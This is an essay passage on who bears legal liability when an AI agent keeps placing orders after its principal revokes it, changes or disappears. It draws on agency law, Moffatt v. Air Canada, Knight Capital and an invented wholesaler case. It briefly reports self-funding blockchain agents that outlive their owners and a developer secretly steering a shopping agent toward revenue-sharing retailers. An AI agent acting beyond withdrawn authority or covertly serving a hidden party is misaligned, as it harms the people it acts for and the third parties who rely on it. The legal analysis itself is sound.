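# Who answers for an AI agent after its principal changes, revokes it, or disappears

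## How an AI agent can outlast the person it acts for

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools and credentials to carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort fault reports and buy supplies, and individuals use them to shop or book travel. Each agent acts for the person or firm that started it and gave it access. That person or firm may later withdraw permission, sell the business, die or stop paying attention, and the software can keep sending messages and placing orders in their name. Someone who dealt with the agent then has what looks like a contract, or has suffered a loss, and wants to know who is responsible.

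Courts have long dealt with the human version of this problem, such as a sales representative who keeps taking orders after being dismissed or a manager who keeps running the affairs of an employer who has died. The judge-made law for such cases, the law of agency, is also a common starting point for AI agents, though lawyers disagree about how well it fits software.

### Principal, agent and third party

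Agency lets one person act with legal effect for another. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a textbook for American law students, illustrates the benefit with a bike-shop owner who can no longer order stock, keep the books and serve customers alone. If other people can buy and sell in her name, she gets more done, and she can leave the tax return to someone who understands tax. In exchange, she is responsible for contracts she has never read. According to the casebook, this is fair because she chose it, since nobody becomes a principal without doing something to create the relationship.

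American lawyers usually take the rules of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a numbered summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts often follow it, though they don't have to. Under § 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes loyalty to the principal, the person it acts for. It arises when the principal shows the agent that they agree to the agent acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents. The agent doesn't have to be paid, so a volunteer who repairs bikes by the owner's handbook, with the owner's agreement, is the owner's agent. Someone who sees a job advert and starts serving customers isn't an agent, because the owner hasn't agreed to it.

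In that definition, both the principal and the agent are persons, and software is not a person. "Legal agent" is therefore a useful term for a person who has agreed to act for a principal under the principal's control, as distinct from an AI agent. Lawyers disagree about whether courts should treat the software as if it were a legal agent.

The third party is an outsider who deals with the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) opens with the Restatement's introduction, which describes agency as usually involving a principal, an agent and a third party. Each pair has its own legal relationship, and one can change without the others. A supplier who takes the agent's order on Tuesday may not know what the principal told the agent on Monday. Much of the trouble over ended authority comes from that gap in knowledge. The law handles it with two kinds of authority,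 one based on what the principal communicates to the agent and the other on what it communicates to the third party.

Under § 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. In the casebook's example, a shop owner sends her assistant out with five dollars for a cup of coffee, and he buys a $12,000 espresso machine on her account. He probably had no actual authority, because nobody could reasonably read her request that way. Authority does extend to whatever the task needs, so a driver taking a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account.

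Courts can draw fine distinctions about what an agent's task includes. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), a son had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, always after talking them over with her. When she entered a nursing home, he signed all the admission papers alone, including an optional agreement to arbitrate disputes. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required for admission, but not the optional agreement.

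*Apparent authority* is a power to affect the principal's legal relations. Under Section 2.03, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". So the agent cannot create it alone. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood's guide for companies that sell shopping agents, gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for the bar. Strictly, her word would not be enough, because the distributor needs something that comes from the bar, such as the title of manager that its owner gave her.

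Two details of § 2.03 matter for software that keeps acting after its authority ends. The power can belong to an "agent or other actor", so the actor need not be the principal's agent at the time, and the power can outlast actual authority. Private limits also don't restrict it. If the shop owner names someone purchasing manager and tells him in confidence never to spend more than $500, a supplier who knows only the title can reasonably sell him $2,000 of tyres.

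### Contract, vicarious liability and negligence

A principal can become liable in three separate ways, and people who ask whether a company is "responsible" for its AI agent often fail to distinguish them.

The first is contract. The casebook lists four grounds on which an agent's contract binds the principal: actual authority, apparent authority, ratification (the principal's later acceptance of an act it had not authorised) and estoppel. Under § 2.05, estoppel applies to people who never gave any sign that the actor was their agent. They are still liable to someone who justifiably relied on the belief that the actor was their agent if they caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or if they knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

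Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without any fault of one's own. Under § 7.07, an employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee here is an agent, paid or unpaid, whose principal has the right to control how the work is done. The employer is not liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer's purposes. A related rule covers apparent authority. In an Open Casebook example, a shop owner tells customers that a helper will assist them with a sale, and the helper lies about what the bike is made of. The owner is liable for the fraud because the helper used the standing she had given him to commit it.

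Negligence concerns the principal's own conduct. Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent, such as when a pizzeria hires a driver it knows drives blindfolded. This liability does not require a legal agent, since people can also be careless with machines.

Whether a claim is in contract or tort affects how much the claimant gets. A supplier with a binding contract can claim what the bargain was worth to it. Tort damages are meant to return the victim to its position before the wrong, and courts are often reluctant to award them for negligence that caused only financial loss.

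### What an AI agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools. It works in a loop: it plans a step, carries it out, looks at what happened and changes the plan if necessary, and it goes round again until it has finished or has to ask a person. Asked to file the receipts from a business trip, for instance, it reads each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the "harness" of instructions and limits around it, the tools, and the environment in which it all runs. For questions of authority a slightly finer division helps:

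- The **model** is the trained program that reads text and decides on the next step. It usually runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company, the host.
- The **instructions** are saved text that the model receives on every run, such as "reorder when stock falls below 200 units" or "ask before spending more than $5,000".
- The **memory** is a store of notes from earlier runs: preferences, past prices, who the usual suppliers are.
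- The **tools** are the services the model can operate, such as email, a payment system or a supplier's ordering page.
- The **credentials** are the tokens, keys or certificates that those services accept as proof of permission.
- The **schedule** (or some other trigger, like an incoming message) starts each run.

A run starts when the clock reaches the set time. The host starts the model and gives it the saved instructions and whatever is in memory. The model decides that stock is low and sends an order through the supplier's ordering system, with the credential attached. The supplier's system checks the credential, finds it valid and takes the order. The result goes back to the model, which continues or finishes, and the agent then waits for the next set time. No person needs to be awake, employed or alive for any of this, and the credential would be the same even if the principal had changed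 its mind an hour earlier.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can save a prompt together with connections to outside services and have it run hourly, nightly or weekly. The task runs on Anthropic's computers, even when the user's laptop is closed. According to Anthropic's documentation, whatever the task does through those connections appears as the user's own act, so code changes carry the user's name and chat messages come from the user's account. New tasks include all of the user's connected services unless the user removes some. The documentation also states that a scheduled start proves only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt beforehand. It is not live input from the user and cannot count as consent to anything the agent does during the run.

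Such a task turns itself off after 72 hours without a working connection to GitHub, the code-hosting service it uses, and goes on hold while the user's subscription is paused. In a company, an administrator can switch off scheduled tasks for everyone. These safeguards depend on accounts and connections, so if a user dies and their bank keeps paying the subscription, the task may keep running for a long time.

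A human employee whose employer had died or closed the firm would probably notice, because the office would be dark, the wages wouldn't arrive, or a colleague would mention the funeral. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent differs because the software stores the instruction, while the purpose stays with the person who wrote it. A capable model might well draw the right conclusion from an email about the firm's closure, but only if it reads that email.

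The tokens that software uses to gain access often expire after a short time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, points out that a long-running task may outlive the token it started with. Developers therefore let agents renew their access automatically, which allows legitimate work to continue but also lets forgotten agents keep their access.

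The number of forgotten agents is hard to estimate because the figures come from companies that sell the remedy. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of those still enabled had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Some of these may be healthy agents with a quarterly job. It is more telling that about a quarter of the dormant agents would start on an unsigned request from outside the company, and that 19% of all the agents held keys that never expire. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which The Paypers reports was commissioned by the vendor Token Security, found unknown agents at 82% of organisations. Only one in five had a process for retiring agents, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues,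 who advise treating the numbers as rough, which seems right. The surveys make it likely that live credentials without an attentive owner are common, but they don't measure how often such an agent goes on to sign a contract or cause harm.

### How a principal drops out

**The principal changes.** The mildest case is a change of staff. Microsoft (2026) calls an agent "orphaned" when its original owner leaves the organisation or moves to another role, and since March 2026 it has let administrators of its business platform assign a new owner. The owner here is an employee, so the company is still the principal, but it has lost the person who was watching the agent. A sale of the business is a bigger change, because the agent may now run for the buyer while its credentials and the suppliers' records still carry the seller's name.

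**The principal revokes the agent.** The principal is present, solvent and easy to find, and has decided that the agent should stop. In law, revocation means withdrawing the agent's authority, while in computing it means cancelling the agent's credential so that other systems refuse it. A company can do either without the other, and the awkward cases arise when it has withdrawn the authority but not cancelled the credential.

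A principal can disappear when an individual dies or a company dissolves. In bankruptcy, the principal may still exist while a court-appointed trustee controls its property. Some principals were never visible. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in the position of responsibility.

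The extreme case is software on public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that hold their own digital wallets and pay for their computing out of what they earn. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or if the online collective that ran the agent drifts apart, nothing on the ledger records the change and the agent goes on trading. It freezes when the wallet is empty, but anyone can restart it by sending it money, even years later. Most of the paper is deliberate fiction about an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but it starts from a kind of agent that already exists. Since 2024, a system called Spore.fun has run agents that hold wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents.

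### The wholesaler's purchasing agent

An invented case, much more ordinary than Spore.fun, shows the difficulties on a small scale. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy its stock. The agent has the usual parts, including a credential that suppliers' systems accept as proof that it orders for the wholesaler. On Monday at 09:00 the wholesaler withdraws the agent's authority, but nobody cancels the credential, and the agent keeps ordering from three suppliers for two more days.

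- **Supplier A** receives an order for $40,000 of goods. It has dealt with the agent for two years, and nobody has told it about the withdrawal.
- **Supplier B** receives an order for $15,000. It had no dealings with the agent before Monday at 09:00. When they first meet, the wholesaler's website still lists the agent.
- **Supplier C** receives an order for $25,000. The notice of revocation had reached its computer system. When the order came in, however, the system relied on a cached status, a stored copy of an earlier check, which still showed the agent as authorised.

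The three orders come to $80,000.

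## Two views of the deployer's responsibility: the AI agent as a tool and as a legal agent

The wholesaler will first tell its three suppliers that it withdrew the agent's authority on Monday at 09:00. That answer makes sense only if the agent had authority in the first place. Many lawyers think it never did, because a business that runs purchasing software is using a machine, which it cannot dismiss. Others would ask, as a court does about a dismissed human buyer, what the business had led the supplier to believe and whether the supplier had since heard otherwise.

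Few people on either side think that today's software meets the legal definition of an agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes an apparent consensus on this point, though he lists several scholars who dissent. The two sides mainly disagree about whether courts should apply the rules for human agents anyway when deciding who pays.

### The case for the tool view

Deborah DeMott drafted the Restatement (Third) as its sole Reporter, so her opinion of what it covers carries weight. In "When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency" (2026), she treats agentic AI as an "instrumentality" that one party builds and another deploys, and not as the legal agent of either. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a largely admiring review, concludes from this that the tool's complexity and how well it works unsupervised make no legal difference.

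The Restatement took the same view in 2006, stating in a comment that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites one article in support and omits scholars who disagreed. Kolt's criticism is fair, but DeMott's argument doesn't depend on the comment. Her argument rests on the elements of an agency relationship, and software lacks nearly all of them.

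An agency relationship joins two persons, meaning human beings, organisations, governments or other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software is none of these, and Mik adds that it can't become one by getting more intelligent, because legal personality comes from legislators. Both sides must also consent. Desai and Riedl observe that software never does, because somebody builds it, somebody (often somebody else) launches it, and it runs. A principal who revokes a human agent's authority therefore ends an arrangement that the agent agreed to and could have ended by resigning. The wholesaler had no such arrangement with its purchasing software, only an account and some settings.

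Loyalty is less clear-cut, since developers could train software to put its user first, and Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, would like them to. But the software has nothing to lose by being disloyal. Courts enforce a human agent's loyalty by making a disloyal agent hand over profits, forfeit pay or pay damages, and these remedies work on people because they want to keep their money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program built to care about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with everyone it worked for, which is the kind of conflict agency law exists to control.

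Treating software as a legal agent also affects whom an outsider can sue. A human agent can owe compensation to its principal and to third parties, and so, in Mik's summary of DeMott, it must have assets of its own. A third party can hold a human agent personally to a contract if the agent concealed that it was acting for someone else, and can usually sue an agent that claimed authority it didn't have. If a court treated the wholesaler's software as an agent and found that it had exceeded its authority, the supplier would be left with a claim against a program that has no assets.

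Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law in an October 2026 article. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He argues that "AI agent" is a functional label, and that a system without legal personality can't give assent, hold property, act as a trustee or bear responsibility in its own right.

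The practical argument for the tool view is that businesses might control their software less if the law treated it as a legal agent. A principal's liability for an agent's torts depends partly on how much control it has over the agent's work. Oliver, again quoted by Kolt, warns that operators could therefore avoid liability by failing to control their software. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. So agency law might excuse deployers in the very cases where their software did something nobody wanted. Under the tool view, a deployer can't avoid liability by arguing that its software exceeded its instructions, just as a firm can't make that argument about a forklift that rolls down a ramp.

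### Moffatt and the statutes on automated contracts

Air Canada made a similar argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

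In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part" of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

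This decision applies the tool view, since it treats the chatbot as part of the business's website and finds the business itself careless. But it doesn't refute the agency view, because Air Canada's argument was bad agency law too. A company is ordinarily liable when its human representative misinforms customers about fares, so a tribunal that had treated the chatbot as an employee would probably have reached the same result. The decision also has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow academics that it was a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also still wanted the chatbot to answer customers, so the tribunal didn't have to consider what happens once a deployer has changed its mind.

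Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or saw the terms. The drafters thought of these programs as tools, despite the word "agent". The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the official comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as the person's tool.

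The wholesaler can't escape its orders merely by showing that no employee saw them. It's less certain whether it can escape them by showing that it had already decided to stop. The Act lets a supplier prove in any manner that an order is attributable to the wholesaler, and it leaves the order's legal effect to the surrounding circumstances and other law. A supplier would argue that it's enough that the wholesaler's own software sent the order through the wholesaler's account.

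The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. As between the parties, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever they agreed on or, if they agreed on nothing, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. After a withdrawal, the parties could disagree about whether the deployer still "uses" the agent. The wholesaler would say that it stopped using the agent at 09:00 on Monday. The supplier would reply that someone who leaves software running with a live credential is still using it. The supplier's reading seems better, since otherwise a deployer could end its responsibility by a private decision.

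The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the deployer didn't expect it. A court applying this rule has to consider what the other party knew, even though the software is not treated as a legal agent.

Two statements by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, concern deception of consumers and do not address whether a company must honour an order its software placed with a supplier. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the commission would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). An FTC release on a proposed policy statement quotes him on companies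 that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological ends.

### Leaving the machine on

If the agent is a tool, the wholesaler delegated nothing to it and so had nothing to revoke on Monday at 09:00. The people in charge decided at that moment to stop using a machine, but they didn't switch it off. Any responsibility for what happened over the next two days comes from that omission.

Under contract law, the supplier can treat the orders as the wholesaler's own. Courts generally judge a contract by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person on the other side, so an unannounced change of mind has no effect. Someone who privately decides to stop reading a magazine but never cancels the subscription still owes for the next issue.

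In negligence, the supplier has to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Foreseeability is often a problem in claims about AI. Kolt notes that § 7.05 of the Restatement, on careless selection and supervision of agents, covers only foreseeable harm, and he doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The problem mostly disappears for a withdrawn agent, because a program that placed orders last week and still has a schedule and a valid credential will very likely place orders this week. Preventing the loss would also have been easy, since someone could have cancelled the credential and emailed the suppliers within the hour. But courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so suppliers will usually prefer to sue in contract.

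*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows how much can go wrong when a company retires software but leaves it in place. Knight, a trading firm, had an automated router that took a customer's order for shares (the "parent" order) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was full. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter of the shares already bought or sold to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

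In July 2012 Knight prepared for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers, and they reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

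The program began on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system started sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the old setting was switched on and Power Peg ran, and it never stopped because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

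In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

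Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, but the code could still run on the eighth server. The SEC examined Knight's own conduct and did not discuss whether the code had authority to trade. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no written rule for testing unused code that might run again. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main risk monitor depended on a person watching a screen that didn't display the limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant.

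The case has limits as a precedent. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and it was charged with breaching a rule for brokers with direct market access, so no court found it negligent. Still, the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, which is close to a court's test for reasonable care. Power Peg also followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent would have chosen what to buy. Knight's counterparties were strangers on an exchange, and nobody had told them that Power Peg was out of use, so the case doesn't show how to treat a supplier who had been told.

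McCullagh's article concludes that when a hacker takes over an AI system, its developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, for example through poor security. This reliance on fault leaves some victims without a remedy under existing law, so he supports considering strict liability or compulsory insurance. The same could happen after a deployer withdraws an agent's authority. A deployer that promptly cancelled the credential and told everyone it could think of might face no negligence claim, even if an order still went through.

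### The case for the agency view

Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, argues that centuries of disputes about human go-betweens have shown where trouble arises, and that the same trouble arises with software. None of them says that software is a legal agent. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and states that he does not examine its direct legal application. Desai and Riedl apply agency law "only by analogy" and call it a mistake to equate software with a human agent.

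Part of it comes from instructions, which are never complete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify the platform, goods or marketing, so the agent has to choose them. Desai and Riedl imagine a busy boss who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier when others would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the job was urgent and a reasonable person could read the request that way. An agent in real doubt may have to ask the principal.

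If the agent and the principal can disagree about what an instruction allows, an outsider who never saw it can't know what it allows. A supplier who receives an order from the wholesaler's agent can't read the agent's saved instructions or memory, so the supplier doesn't know whether the wholesaler told the agent to stop at $5,000 or to stop altogether. Mik accepts this part of the argument, agreeing that third parties cannot determine what the instructions were or whether the tool was working correctly.

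Desai and Riedl explain what would happen if the law sided with principals every time. Agents would make contracts, and principals would keep the profitable ones and disown the rest. Third parties would learn not to rely on agents, and a business could no longer do more by having other people act for it. (They criticise Kolt for leaving third parties out of his account, with some justice, since his main concern is how agents fail their own users.)

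Courts avoid this by tying the outcome to what the third party knew. If an authorised agent says whom it represents, the contract is between the third party and the principal. If the agent says only that it represents someone, the agent becomes a party too, because the third party had no way to judge an unnamed principal's credit. If the agent gives no sign that a principal exists, the third party deals with the agent as if the agent were buying for itself. In each case the third party has a contract with someone whose solvency it could assess.

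The same reasoning applies to an agent whose permission has ended. The wholesaler knows its own instructions and can tell people when they change, so it should bear the risk of limits it didn't disclose, while a supplier who has notice of a limit bears the risk of ignoring it. The scope of an agent's authority also helps decide who bears the risk of absurd orders. Desai and Riedl mention the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry that an agent asked for a pizza might order a thousand. A pizzeria that gets such an order from a private flat has good reason to check, and if it starts baking without checking, it can't easily say it reasonably believed the customer wanted them. The tool view can also deal with this through the law of mistake, but agency lawyers already ask whether the seller's belief was reasonable.

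The two views differ less on tort. Kolt proposes that the law could hold people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents liable for their own carelessness, under a rule like § 7.05. He would divide responsibility among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. Forgetting to switch off an agent counts against its deployer under both this test and DeMott's.

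Some writers go further than Kolt. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law should use agency to attribute an AI system's conduct to people, which would achieve the practical aims of AI personhood without granting software moral standing. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also proposes applying agency law to AI and updating it over time. *AI agent agency* argues almost the opposite, that applying agency law to AI is misleading because human and AI agents differ in structure. When a company runs an AI agent for its customers, the company itself may be a legal agent, and its influence over the software raises further questions.

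### Where the two sides answer each other

DeMott's main warning is that people who draw selectively on agency law to describe AI agents risk "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. A principal takes on liability for its agent's contracts, and in return it is owed duties of loyalty and care, can sue the agent, and often has someone who will notice when things go wrong. A court that applied only the parts of agency law that bind the wholesaler would impose the burdens of having an agent on a business that never had the benefits.

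Courts and scholars often apply parts of agency law to people who aren't legal agents. Kolt points to Jill Fisch and Hillary Sale, who proposed a "quasi-agency" approach to securities analysts, even though analysts aren't agents of the investors who read their reports. Some parts of agency law are easier to apply this way than others. The duty of loyalty makes little sense without an agent who can be disloyal, but § 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency already extends apparent authority to actors who aren't agents.

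DeMott accepts something like this herself. She allows that apparent agency and apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" where someone holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with third parties. One of Mik's two objections is that this concession is unnecessary, because if the software is a tool, its user is already liable and a court doesn't need apparent authority to hold them so. This is right where the only question is whether the deployer must answer for what the tool did. It's less convincing where the deployer has a defence against one supplier but not another, because the rule that the user is liable gives no reason to treat the two suppliers differently.

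Mik's other objection is that apparent authority requires the third party to see two entities, a principal and someone who seems to act for it. She says a shopper who talks to a bot on Amazon's website would probably not separate the bot from Amazon. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't separate Air Canada from its chatbot either. Distinguishing the two entities would be even harder when the software works in the background or when two AI agents deal with each other.

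For consumer chatbots, Mik seems to be correct. The wholesaler's case is harder to decide. If a supplier's records list the wholesaler's purchasing agent by name, with its own credential and spending limit, the staff who set up that entry plainly thought of the agent as something separate that could lose its access while the wholesaler remained a customer. But businesses also keep records of passwords and company cards, and nobody thinks of a company card as a representative. A court could go either way, and the result may depend on small facts, such as whether the agent signs its messages with its own name or the firm's.

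If the supplier sees only one entity, though, the deployer is hardly better off. The supplier believes it's dealing directly with the wholesaler, and a court would hold the wholesaler to what its messages reasonably appeared to mean. Mik's objection therefore affects which doctrine applies much more than it affects who pays.

The most awkward consequence of treating an AI agent as a legal agent concerns knowledge. Agency law treats a principal as having notice of facts its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. This stops a business from avoiding notice by acting through others. DeMott thinks the rule could "simplify litigation" if it applied to AI agents, because outsiders struggle to prove what happened inside an opaque system. But she also lists it among the consequences that should make people hesitate to call software an agent, since a deployer might then be treated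 as knowing everything its software had processed or could have inferred.

Suppose a manufacturer emails a wholesaler's purchasing address to warn that a kettle has a faulty switch. The wholesaler's AI agent processes the message, files it and keeps ordering the kettle. If a human buyer had done this, the wholesaler would count as knowing about the switch, and it's hard to see why using software to read its email should change that. But the model behind the agent may also have learned something about the switch from an old report in its training data. Mik objects that the doctrine of imputed knowledge concerns knowledge in human brains, and that anything in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would be difficult to extract. Kolt says that what AI agents "know", and whether they report it accurately, is an open scientific question.

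A court could sensibly consider messages and logs, which people can find and read, but not the model's weights. It might not need the doctrine even for messages and logs. The SEC treated Knight's 97 emails as a missed opportunity to catch the fault before the market opened, without having to decide what the router knew.

### One loss or three

The tool view tends to treat the wholesaler's three orders alike. The same software placed all three after the same people had failed to switch it off, and the fault was complete by Monday morning, before any supplier acted. On this view, the $80,000 is a single loss with a single cause. The agency view separates the orders by what each supplier knew: whether it had dealt with the agent before, what the wholesaler had shown it, and whether news of the withdrawal had reached it.

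Someone who holds the tool view can still take the supplier's knowledge into account. Under ordinary contract law, a supplier can't enforce an order it knew the wholesaler didn't mean to place. The UNCITRAL rule on surprises has a similar effect, and in negligence a careless claimant may recover less. But on this view the deployer has to raise the supplier's knowledge as an exception, after the court has found the deployer answerable in general. In agency law that knowledge matters from the start, because a supplier who relies on apparent authority has to show a reasonable belief, traceable to the wholesaler, that the agent had authority.

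The choice between the two views therefore matters most for an order like Supplier C's, where the notice had arrived but the supplier's system relied on an older record. The wholesaler is the obvious party to pay if the agent is treated as an unattended machine. If the case instead depends on what the supplier had reason to believe, the supplier would have to explain why its system hadn't taken the notice into account.

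## The view that developers and hosts should answer for agents they still control

The wholesaler and its suppliers didn't build the purchasing agent, and they don't own the computers it runs on. Some scholars and lawmakers therefore look to the developer, which made the model or the agent software, and to the host, which runs the agent. Often one company is both.

The case for holding developers and hosts responsible is strongest when the deployer has gone. Suppose the wholesaler shuts down and the agent goes on placing orders every Monday from the developer's data centre. A supplier who complains to the wholesaler gets no reply, but the developer could end the schedule in minutes. Developers already use this power. Anthropic, for example, puts a user's scheduled tasks on hold when the subscription is paused. The developer also decided in advance whether the agent's permission would expire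 and whether the agent would ask before making a large purchase.

This argument relies on the developer having both influence over the agent and the power to stop it, but a company can have one without the other. For example, a cloud company that only rents out computers can stop an agent whose conduct it never shaped, while a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has shaped the agent's conduct but can't stop it. The argument is also weaker in the wholesaler's original case, because the wholesaler was still in business on Monday morning and could have cancelled the credential itself.

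### Developers as "shadow principals"

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep extensive, lasting influence over an agent even while it appears to act for the user. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because users can't easily see this influence, but accepts that the influence is incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase for platforms and advertisers as well as developers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. Agency law has no category for such a developer. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape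 an agent's behaviour, which doesn't fit a relationship between one principal and one agent.

Lee's point matters for withdrawal because the developer's instructions continue after the deployer's authority ends. If the developer had told the wholesaler's agent to prefer certain brands, the agent would still prefer them on Tuesday, when the developer might be the only party that still wanted anything from it.

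This doesn't mean the developer should pay for the goods. The agent was buying the $40,000 of kettles for the wholesaler, and the developer has no use for them. Lee proposes reworking existing agency-law duties, such as loyalty, to take account of developers. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* similarly recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in fields like finance and health care. Such a duty would help a user whose agent was secretly working for a retailer, but it would do much less for a supplier, who doesn't expect loyalty from the buyer's agent.

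Courts may also hold some developers liable as agents themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge in California let a claim go ahead in 2024 on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. Because the alleged agent was the vendor, a company with assets, the usual objection that software can't be sued doesn't arise. But the judge had not decided whether the vendor was liable, and the vendor was working for employers who wanted its services.

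### Yao's test for when an agent has drifted

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to say when the developer should pay for a harm and when the user should. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thought that people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to what the other does. Software doesn't share plans in this sense, but Yao thinks a court can still look for the point at which the agent left the plan the user had approved.

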